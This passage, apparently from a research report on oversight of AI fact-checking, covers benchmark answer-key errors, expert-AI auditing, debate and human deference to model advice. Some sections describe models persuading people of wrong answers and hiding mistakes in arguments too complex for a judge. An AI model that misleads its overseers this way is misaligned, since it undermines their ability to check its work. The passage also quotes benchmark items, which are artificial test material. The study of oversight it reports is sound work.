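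Differences between countries may explain some of the trouble that the mostly British-trained clinicians had with US exam questions, but probably not most of it. One reviewer, a surgical resident who had passed all the US licensing exams, agreed with the answer key on 57% of questions, the same share as a doctor who was still completing the British licensing process. Each answered only 35 questions, so this comparison could have missed a moderate advantage for the US-qualified reviewer.

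### Errors in answer keys

Errors in an answer key distort the measured accuracy of any checker scored against it. Suppose a checker judges a share *a* of true-or-false claims correctly, the key is wrong on a share *e*, and their errors are independent. The measured accuracy is then *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. If the checker is right on 95% of claims and the key is wrong on 10%, the checker will score 86%. A perfect checker would score 90%. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the key will score above its true accuracy.

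Answer keys contain errors even in subjects that anyone can check. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found wrong labels in fifteen benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models. In one arithmetic problem, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The key gives 9 as the number he brought. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found more faulty questions in two sets of school mathematics that an earlier audit had revised. Some keys treated percentage growth as linear. A single audit of a specialist test has probably missed errors too, since one audit was not enough for school mathematics.

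*GPQA* Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, seems to be among the cleaner specialist tests. It includes a question only if two independent experts answered it correctly and most non-experts did not. Recchia and colleagues still set aside seven questions because their experts disagreed with the question's author. For several of these, one of the original experts had also expressed doubt.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of models' answers to look for faulty questions and flagged 6 of 165 from *GPQA* Diamond. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same option, which the answer key marked as wrong. An error in the key would produce this pattern, but so would a convincing wrong option. The audit couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it treated all the *GPQA* keys as correct, on the grounds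 that non-experts can't judge them reliably.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* has had more serious problems. It contains 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. Human reviewers saw a question only if leading models had failed it, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors. About 13,000 questions reached the reviewers, from more than 70,000 attempts.

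This filter tends to concentrate errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions they miss and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, and the human reviewers have to find them.

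The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had graduate degrees in their fields, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. The exam's organisers later did their own check and put the figure at 18%.

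*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole test. Outside experts reviewed each question, and several models attempted it eight times to show where their answers consistently differed from the answer key. In-house experts then made the final decisions, keeping 668 questions unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain.

Many of the 73% of questions that failed the first check had faults only in their wording or in the explanation of the answer, so the share of wrong answers was lower. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed, 38% had a wrong answer. If biology and medicine questions failed as often as questions across the whole test, about 28% of their answers were wrong, close to FutureHouse's figure. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the experts could neither confirm nor reject most of the answers to the questions that failed.

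One of the corrected questions was about speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text and a stronger one accepts or rejects each token. Respondents had to give the probability that a token is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The acceptance probability is min(1, *P*<sub>target</sub>/*P*<sub>draft</sub>), and the two probabilities are equal, so the answer is exactly 1. The original answer key gave less than 1, because graphics chips can round the two calculations slightly differently. This does happen on real hardware, which may be why the reviewers accepted the answer, but it isn't a property of the method.

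The corrections raised models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of this gain may be artificial. The models' answers helped to identify faulty questions and sometimes to suggest repairs, so the new answer keys may be biased towards what models tend to say. The ranking of the models stayed the same, which suggests that a flawed test can still show which model is better even if it measures each model's ability poorly.

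*From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of 612 medical exam questions, most of which the leading models had disagreed on or got wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question before judging the answer key, and a second reviewer then tried to defend the key. Of 136 objections to the key, 125 held up. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

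The audit also included 94 questions on which all twelve tested models were marked wrong and at least eight gave the same answer. The auditor's objection to the answer key survived on 59 of them. So when models agree on a "wrong" answer, the key may well be wrong. But the auditor was itself a language model and may have shared the other models' mistakes, and clinicians have yet to review its objections.

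### Why agreement does not prove experts right

Researchers often cite agreement between experts as evidence that an answer key is reliable, but this works only if the experts reach their verdicts independently. If two reviewers work independently and each judges 80% of claims correctly, they will agree on 68% of the claims (0.8² + 0.2²), and 94% of their shared verdicts will be right (0.64/0.68). If the second reviewer instead copies the first reviewer's verdict on half the claims, agreement rises to 84%, which makes the key look more reliable, but the proportion of shared verdicts that are right falls to 86%. Huang and colleagues saw this kind of deference in their pilot study.

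Experts who never see each other's work can still make the same mistakes. In *FindTheFlaws*, the first clinician agreed with the answer key on 52% of questions and the second on about 54%. Both rejected the key's answer on 97 of the 319 questions, compared with about 70 expected if their disagreements with the key had been independent. Hard questions, shared training or a faulty key could each explain the excess, so their shared rejection does not prove the key wrong.

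By dropping those 97 questions, Recchia and colleagues in effect counted a question as reliable if at least one of the two clinicians agreed with the doctor who wrote the key. The clinicians' agreement seems to have depended partly on what they knew about the model. The share of questions that counted as reliable rose from 63% to 75% after the warning about the model's poor results, although the two batches contained different questions.

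*ReFACT* also dropped disputed items. Doing so makes an answer key cleaner, but a checker's score is then only weak evidence of how it would handle disputed claims.

Some disputes between experts are about the rules themselves. One of the two Lojban experts objected to 18 of the 48 questions in that language because both answers broke a rule of sentence construction. The other replied that speakers disagree about whether breaking the rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. A third expert could have broken the tie, but that would not have settled whether such sentences are ungrammatical.

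Experts also disagree with themselves. About a month after finishing, Huang and colleagues' experts judged the natural claims again and could see all the models' verdicts and reasons. They repeated their earlier verdict 92.7% of the time. A checker that disagreed with 7% of the original labels would therefore match them about as well as the experts did the second time.

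## Can people and models together catch what each misses alone?

To correct mistakes in the answer key for *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues used a method called Audit-then-Score, which lets a checker contest a label before the label counts against it. It has five steps:

1. Experts label every claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and the key stores each label with a reason.
2. A checker judges the same claims. Where its verdict differs from the key, it files a dispute with its own verdict and evidence.
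3. An expert compares the two sets of reasons and accepts the dispute only if the checker's case is stronger.
4. Accepted disputes change the labels and reasons in the key.
5. Only then do the researchers score the checker, using the updated key.

One report on language learning claimed that a study had linked positive emotions, such as hope, to higher engagement (a correlation of 0.798) and negative ones, such as anxiety, to lower participation. Suppose an expert labels this claim "supported" because the study does contain that correlation. A checker disputes the label, quoting a passage which shows that the study treated all "achievement emotions" as a single measure, without separating positive from negative. The expert rereads the study, agrees and changes the label to "contradicted". The checker gets credit for a verdict that would have been marked wrong under the original label, and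 any checker that accepted the claim loses a point. The final label and its reason come from *DeepFact*, but the rest of the labeling and scoring described here is hypothetical.

On their own, the PhD students judged 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. They then audited SmolAgents, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, and DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, in that order, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%. The number of claims they had to check fell from 621 in the first pass to 361, 247 and 182 in the audits.

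The table shows what happened to the 143 known-answer claims in the first audit.

| Expert's first label | Checker's verdict | Expert's label after the audit | Share of claims | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
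| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

Across all 143 claims, the experts adopted a correct verdict from the checker in 22.4% of cases, resisted a wrong one in 13.3% and were misled in 2.8%. These shares include claims on which there was nothing to decide. On the 63 claims where only the checker or only the experts were right, the experts ended up with the right label 51 times, or 81%. The checker alone was right on 104 claims and the experts alone on 87, but the audited key was right on 115. So the experts did better than they would have by accepting everything the checker told them.

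The last row shows the method's main weakness. If the expert and the checker make the same mistake, nobody disputes the label, and the error remains until a better checker catches it.

### Fewer audits, and models as auditors

Huang and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if the experts had audited only a random part of the disputes in each round. After three rounds, accuracy would have reached 76.2% with a quarter of the disputes audited, 85.3% with half, and 89.5% with three quarters. Auditing half the disputes would therefore have given about four fifths of the gain from auditing them all. Requiring a model to approve each change as well made little difference, raising accuracy by about two points in the second audit and lowering it by less than one point in the third.

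They then replaced the experts with models. Each of three checkers judged the claims alone and then audited another checker, choosing between that checker's verdicts and its own. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the audited checker had been alone. A weak checker auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong one auditing a weak one, which suggests that the available evidence limits accuracy more than the auditor's skill does.

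This is encouraging, but most of the test claims contained planted errors that could be confirmed by checking a source. Model auditors may do much worse on claims that specialists dispute, or on errors that both the auditor and the checker make. Huang and colleagues plan to have models make most future updates to the key, and to have experts review it again when more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

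### How much of the gain comes from auditing?

The 30-point rise has several possible causes. In each round, the experts saw a checker's verdicts, looked at the same claims again, and got evidence from a stronger model than before. No group of experts rechecked the claims without a checker, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

Growing suspicion could also have raised the score, because 84% of the known-answer claims were false. Suspicion is unlikely to be the main cause, though, since the final key still labels 73% of the claims without planted errors as supported.

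Familiarity probably helped somewhat. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) had paid online raters check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Raters working without help were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave of the study and 82.7% in a later wave, after many of them had practised. The experts in *DeepFact* may have gained more than this from familiarity, because they returned to the same claims, or less, because they already knew their subjects.

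The results of the first audit suggest that the disputes themselves, more than a second look, led experts to correct their labels. The experts corrected 32 of their 40 wrong labels when the checker was right, but none of the 16 when the checker was wrong too. If a second look were enough, they should have corrected some of those 16. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experts had little reason to reopen a claim that nobody disputed, and claims that both an expert and a model get wrong are probably harder.

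A dispute shows the expert where to look again and supplies evidence. To separate these effects, one group of experts could get the full dispute and another only a note to recheck the claim. The evidence is probably important for many planted errors. In one report, Huang and colleagues changed "about one" antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria to one per 300. A microbiologist could reread that sentence without noticing the error, but would see it on opening the source.

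The first 20 points of the gain therefore seem to come mostly from disputes and their evidence. The last 10 are harder to explain, because the checkers got stronger while the experts were seeing the claims for a third and fourth time.

Experts don't always audit this well. In *DeepFact*, they knew that both they and the checkers could be wrong, but not how good each checker was. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model judge's ratings of teaching videos. They caught only 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also rarely changed their own ratings (21% of the time when the judge was wrong and 17% when it was right). Teaching quality is more a matter of opinion than most scientific claims, which may explain part of the difference.

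### Helping people who lack the expertise

Most people who read a specialist answer lack the expertise to settle a dispute about it. Researchers usually test whether a model can make up for this with a method called sandwiching. They choose questions on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then answer with the model's help, and the researchers score their answers against the experts'.

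In a promising early test by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could chat with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one turn were less likely to be right. The gain may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. This beats both the person and the model as long as each can correctly answer questions the other can't, but it involves no checking, and its advantage shrinks as models improve.

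A model's written critique of an answer should help more because it gives the reader specific faults to check. In another early experiment, which Recchia and colleagues describe in *FindTheFlaws*, people who saw a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. But anyone with the original text could check a summary, whereas a critique of a specialist answer may contain an error that the reader can't detect.

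A critique, like a model judge, can be right that an answer contains an error but wrong about where the error is. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that tests of critiques should check whether they identify the actual error. Most earlier work on oversight scored only the final verdict.

The newest experiments show that simple help does little on hard questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave online raters questions from several tests, including *GPQA* Diamond and *Humanity's Last Exam*. On *GPQA* Diamond, a majority vote of unaided raters was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5-mini. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, the figures were 12.5% and 19.3%.

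Xu and colleagues then selected the questions the model was least confident about across all the tests, and showed raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain came mainly from questions the model got right. The raters also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

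Another method split each question into sub-questions and gave people the ones the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 18 points on *Humanity's Last Exam* but fell by about 42 points on *GPQA* Diamond. Both figures come from very few questions, so they mostly show that the method is unpredictable.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018. The method relies on false claims being easier to refute than to defend. If a debater claims that a faulty RNA molecule passes to every descendant cell, its opponent can point out that RNA soon breaks down, and the judge only has to follow that one exchange.

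Truth may not have this advantage on specialist questions. A model may identify the right answer from patterns it can't explain, and a wrong answer may be easier for it to argue for. It can also hide a mistake in an argument too long and complicated for the judge to follow. In results up to 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it often did no better than letting the judge answer directly.

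*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each topic had ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Non-experts chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. A separate group questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time.

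Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single advocate. The rise looks large partly because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging by the percentages, that group had about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Averaged over all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 58%, which is more convincing, but many judgments were still wrong.

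Combining several people's judgments helped a little more. A vote weighted by each person's confidence reached 65.3%, while discussion among the judges added nothing. Confidence was a useful signal, since people who were very confident after the debate were right about three quarters of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments met the highest confidence cut-off.

Debate was less reliable with models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this fall could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a better result for models on claims about COVID-19. After a debate, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% of claims correctly, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

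Debate may also become less useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but all four methods succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger.

These tests leave out an important difficulty in finding a subtle factual error, which is working out which claim to doubt. Carro and colleagues gave people two competing statements, so the participants already knew what the disagreement was about, but someone reading a long answer has no such hint. Debate could help with an error, but only after a checker has found a suspicious claim.

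### When help misleads

People often trust a model's advice even when it is consistently wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the good assistants 67% of the time and the bad ones 21%. Without this feedback, the good assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad ones 48%. Users who ask specialist questions rarely get such feedback unless an error later causes visible trouble.

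Looking things up doesn't necessarily protect people either. Recchia and colleagues studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants read long answers by GPT-4, researched them online, and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. In a separate experiment, GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and some participants read its arguments for both options before talking to it. This improved their accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall.

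According to *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), experts taking a test with an AI assistant mostly used it to confirm their own answers. They were also more likely than non-experts to notice and ignore its hallucinations.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of deference. The researchers collected judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions and transcripts of possibly deceptive models. Panels of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The panels and Claude made different mistakes, so choosing whichever was right each time they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

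Help from a model removed much of this potential. Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without the model's confidence. The panels' accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, but their overall accuracy barely changed because they did better on items that Sonnet got right. Another form of help split each task into parts and filled in most of the answers. It raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, which would look like a success on its own, but the panels still corrected far fewer of the model's errors than they did without help. The help may have looked worse than it needed to because the assistants could not search the web, while the comparison models could on the factual questions.

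The table compares several kinds of help. It gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, depending on whether the model was right.

| Study | What people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Three answers with reasons | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | Subtasks, mostly filled in | +11.5 | −14.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Two answers with reasons | +17.4 | +5.3 (could be chance) |
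| Jain and colleagues | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | about +15 | Significant fall |
| Jain and colleagues | Quoted evidence only | +8.0 | +2.5 (could be chance) |

### Help that a reader can check

The last two rows come from an experiment in which Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help. Their source-based checker quotes passages, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They hid parts of this output to test which parts helped people and which misled them.

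The comparison used 280 sentences about which the checker was unsure. People who saw its reasoning and verdicts did best when it was right, but worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Only the quoted evidence, shown with the search results, helped when the checker was right without doing harm when it was wrong, probably because a quotation can be useful even if the checker draws the wrong conclusion from it. Showing people two opposing sets of arguments neither helped nor misled them.

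This division of labour also improved accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences. The checker alone was right on 87.7%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the 280 uncertain sentences, and to 91.3% when they also had the quoted evidence. Practice may explain part of the second gain, since accuracy reached 90.3% in a later wave when people had no help. By then the quoted evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing people the checker's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

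The approach depends on the checker being unsure when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by how often 50 runs of the checker gave the same verdict. Like other consistency checks, this would miss an error that the checker makes every time. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers. On average, even the best way of choosing between people and models did slightly worse than using the better of the two alone.

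Evidence can also save time when the task is well defined. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gives citations to people reviewing court cases in which the defendant has not responded. With the assistant, reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance on a written-off debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and worked 24 to 34% faster. The balance and address are in the case file, so a reviewer can follow a citation and see whether it is correct.

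The amount a reader has to search through also matters. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they had to read long records of an AI agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster. However, seeing the steps could give people a reason to trust an answer they had not really checked.

A good aid for catching subtle factual errors would therefore mark the suspicious words and quote the source beside them. For the soil bacteria, it would highlight "one in every 300" next to the source's figure of one per 1,000. Even a non-expert could see that the numbers differ and open the source to check that both describe the same thing. None of these experiments isolated the effect of marking the exact words, so the benefit of doing so is a reasonable guess.

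Quotations are less useful when the error is an omission or the literature is divided. A reader who sees one accurate quotation about ADHD drugs and heart disease can't tell whether newer studies found something else. Finding those studies and deciding which to believe still takes a specialist or a much more thorough search.

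## How does training on matched true and false answers work, and does it help?

Developers can also train a checker on the kind of error it tends to miss. In contrastive training, the model learns from matched pairs of answers to the same question, one true and one false. If the two answers differ only in the fact at issue, the model can't tell them apart by length, tone or topic, so it has to rely on the error itself.

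A model trained on an ordinary collection of true and false answers can learn shortcuts instead of learning to detect factual errors. If the false answers tend to be shorter, for instance, the model can get a good training score by flagging short answers. Hard negatives, which are false examples that closely resemble true ones, remove most of these shortcuts.

In *ReFACT*, Wang and colleagues recommended contrastive training with hard negatives because the models they tested often marked correct technical terms as errors and missed the altered one. They also recommended training models to locate errors and linking the names in an answer to known entities. They tested none of these remedies, so the evidence comes from other work, mostly on small models.

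### Making a matched pair

Suppose someone wants a pair of answers to the question of how aspirin reduces inflammation. The work has five steps:

1. Start from a verified answer, such as "Aspirin reduces inflammation mainly by blocking cyclooxygenase, an enzyme that cells need to make prostaglandins." Prostaglandins are molecules that promote swelling and pain.
2. Change one fact, for example by replacing "cyclooxygenase" with "phospholipase A2".
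3. Confirm that the new answer is false. Cells need phospholipase A2 to make prostaglandins too, so the end of the sentence is still true, but aspirin's main target is cyclooxygenase. This step takes subject knowledge, because some changes don't create an error. "Prostaglandin H synthase", for example, is another name for cyclooxygenase.
4. Compare length and style. The false answer has 115 characters and the true one 113, and the rest of the wording is identical.
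5. Rate the difficulty, for example by showing both answers to several models and counting how many choose the false one.

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automated most of this for 10,000 medical research questions from PubMedQA, an existing collection. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, read each question with its correct answer and source text, then wrote a false answer within 10% of the correct one's length. Three other models saw both answers without the source and chose the one that seemed more accurate. A false answer was rated hard if it fooled all three models, medium if it fooled two and easy if it fooled one. If repeated attempts fooled no model, the system kept the candidate most similar to the correct answer and rated it easy.

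The weak point is the check that the new answer is false. Another model estimated whether each answer implied the other, and the system kept the pair if the lower of the two scores was below 0.75. This can show that the answers differ in meaning, but not that the new one is wrong. For two of the dataset's four error categories, the example answers are true. In the example of incomplete information, the answer is that penicillin treats strep throat because it "kills bacteria". In the example of misinterpreting the question, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer describes what vitamin C does in the body.

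Misinterpretation makes up 76% of MedHallu, so a model trained on the dataset may learn mostly to spot answers that miss the point. That is useful, but it is different from finding one wrong word. Even the false answers about mechanisms can change several details at once. In MedHallu's aspirin example, the false answer is that the drug blocks calcium channels, prevents histamine release and suppresses T cells.

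*ReFACT*'s pairs are closer to the ideal, partly because people rejected many of the changes a model proposed. *MedHallu* describes a process with minimal human intervention, so some of its labels are probably wrong.

### Three training objectives

A training objective is a formula that turns a model's output into a number called the loss. Training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller.

The simplest objective is classification, which treats each answer separately. The detector reads an answer and gives a probability *q* that it is false. The loss is

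−[*y* ln *q* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *q*)]

where *y* is 1 if the answer is false and 0 if it is true. If the detector gives the false aspirin answer a probability of 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is only 0.11.

Matched pairs help here even though the formula doesn't compare the two answers. Consider a simple detector that multiplies each feature of an answer, such as its length, by a weight and adds up the results. If a feature has the same value *v* in both answers, the pair changes its weight in proportion to *v*(1 − *q*<sub>F</sub> − *q*<sub>T</sub>), where *q*<sub>F</sub> and *q*<sub>T</sub> are the detector's probabilities for the false and true answers. Both probabilities are about 0.5 at the start, so a pair of equal length changes the weight on length by about zero, and only features that differ between the answers gain weight.

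A margin loss compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, used the loss

max(0, *d*⁺ − *d*⁻ + *α*)

Here *d*⁺ is the distance between two paraphrases of the same claim with its source document. The distance between a supported and an unsupported claim about the same document is *d*⁻, and *α* is a margin, which they set to 1.5. The loss reaches zero only when the true and false claims are at least 1.5 further apart than the paraphrases. If *d*⁺ is 0.2 and *d*⁻ is 0.3, for example, the loss is 1.4. If training moves them to 0.1 and 1.7, it is 0. (Lin and colleagues define *d* as cosine similarity, which would reward the model for moving paraphrases apart, so they presumably meant a distance.)

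This loss trains only the embeddings. Lin and colleagues then add a small classifier that predicts from an embedding whether the document supports the claim.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model to prefer one text over another. Its loss is

−ln *σ*(*β*[(ln *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) − ln *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)) − (ln *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) − ln *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*))])

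The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred text (the true answer) and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected text (the false one).
- *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training, called the policy, writes *y* in response to *x*. The subscript *θ* stands for its parameters.
- *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before training.
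- *β* controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model. A smaller value lets it move further.
- *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The first pair of round brackets holds the policy's log-probability gap between the true and false answers, and the second holds the reference model's. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and the reference gap is −1, so the original model was 2.7 times as likely to write the false aspirin answer as the true one. At the start of training the two gaps are equal, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. After some training the policy's gap is 2, so the policy is now 7.4 times as likely to write the true answer as the false one. The difference between the gaps is 2 − (−1) = 3, and multiplying by *β* gives 0.3. Since *σ*(0.3) is 0.574, the loss is now −ln 0.574, or about 0.554.

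The preference has reversed, but the loss has fallen by only a fifth, so training will keep widening the gap. Matching the answers also focuses this objective on the error. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Both aspirin answers begin with the same six words, so the contributions of those words cancel, and the gap comes entirely from the enzyme's name and the words after it.

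DPO on matched answers trains a model to write the true one, but a checker has to label answers it did not write. Developers can instead apply DPO to the labels "true" and "false", with the correct label as the preferred text and the wrong one as the rejected text. Or they can train on the answers and hope that learning to write true ones also improves checking.

### HaluCheck

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train HaluCheck, a pair of checkers based on Meta's 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. They trained it on 9,000 pairs from MedHallu and 8,000 from HaluEval, a general collection of true and false answers. The paper describes the paired texts as answers but tests the models on labels, and it doesn't explain how training on answers teaches the models to assign labels.

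To rate difficulty, the researchers used MiniCheck, a small model that estimates the probability that a document supports a claim. They scored each false answer against its source, dropped those below 25%, and trained on the rest from lowest score to highest, so the model saw the easiest false answers first. One question was whether chemotherapy before the main treatment has a role in a cancer of the nose and throat. The flat denial "No, chemotherapy has no role" scored 24%, while a carefully written falsehood about early-stage patients scored 43%.

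The test sets were 1,000 MedHallu questions and 2,000 HaluEval items that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Model | MedHallu F1 | MedHallu accuracy | HaluEval F1 | HaluEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.108 | 49.4% | 0.366 | 46.6% |
| HaluCheck 1B | 0.664 | 52.7% | 0.611 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.499 | 56.6% | 0.726 | 73.2% |
| HaluCheck 3B | 0.759 | 78.2% | 0.753 | 76.7% |

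The 3B model improved greatly on MedHallu. Its precision of 0.845 implies that it caught about 69% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 13% of the true ones. Its F1 was slightly above GPT-4o's 0.737, but the comparison may be unfair because GPT-4o's score matches the one *MedHallu* reports for a test without the source text, while the prompt described for HaluCheck includes that text.

On HaluEval, F1 rose only from 0.726 to 0.753, and the real gain is probably smaller. Another table in the paper gives 0.733 for the same model, which fits its precision and accuracy if half of the answers were false. In that case, the trained model caught fewer false answers than before (64% instead of 71%) and was more accurate only because it raised fewer false alarms.

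After training, the 1B model could barely tell false answers from true ones. Its F1 of 0.664 on MedHallu is about what flagging every answer would score, and its precision implies that it flagged roughly 95% of the false answers and 91% of the true ones. The paper's text gives the F1 as 0.711, but F1 cannot exceed 0.68 with an accuracy of 52.7% on a balanced set, so the table's 0.664 is more likely to be right. On HaluEval, the 1B model flagged true answers slightly more often than false ones.

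Hard negatives account for only part of the 3B model's improvement. The researchers also trained a version on ordinary wrong answers, which they collected by asking a language model the questions and keeping its incorrect responses. This version reached 71.7% accuracy on MedHallu, so about 70% of the gain did not require carefully written falsehoods.

The order of training also seems to have mattered. With false answers selected at random, F1 was 0.694 on MedHallu and 0.631 on HaluEval, where the model had scored 0.726 before any training. Differences this large suggest that the results depend heavily on the details of training, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between repeated runs. The researchers also appear to have used the same 1,000 MedHallu questions to monitor training and to run the final test, which could have inflated the MedHallu score.

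The model also improved on three other datasets without further training. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 57.3% on DROP, which tests reading comprehension, from 56.1% to 62.5% on CovidQA, and from 55.2% to 57.7% on PubMedQA. The average rose from 54.6% to 59.2%. PubMedQA wasn't entirely new to the model, since MedHallu takes its questions from there, but it showed the smallest gain. The gains on the other two are evidence that the training transfers, although a checker that is wrong on about 40% of answers would be of little use in practice.

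### Better pairs and fresher errors

Lin and colleagues compared matched pairs with random ones more directly, testing detectors on 11 datasets of claims with source documents. A classifier trained without any pairs averaged an F1 of 76.8 out of 100. Adding random pairs raised it to 77.4, and adding pairs about the same document raised it to 79.1.

Most of that advantage comes from one dataset of news summaries, where matched pairs scored 92.0 and random pairs 77.2. The other ten datasets averaged 77.4 without pairs, 77.5 with random pairs and 77.9 with matched pairs. Lin and colleagues made the paraphrases by translating each text into another language and back, and the choice of language had a larger effect. The average F1 was 77.4 with Chinese alone but 72.0 with Spanish alone. The benefit of matching is therefore uncertain in this experiment. The matching was also loose, because two claims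 about the same document can concern quite different facts.

In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to check a news summary against its source while another model was still writing the summary. Their first version learned from summaries in which GPT-4 had marked naturally occurring errors. It often missed small changes of detail, unsupported inferences and vague general statements, so they added subtle errors to the training data.

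They then had an OpenAI model write new summaries, each with one marked error. They asked for one of four kinds of error: a plausible inference that the source doesn't state, a wrong minor detail such as a date or count, an unsupported emotional or symbolic interpretation, or several facts merged into an inaccurate generalisation. In one summary, New Zealand's 120-member parliament became a "170-member parliament".

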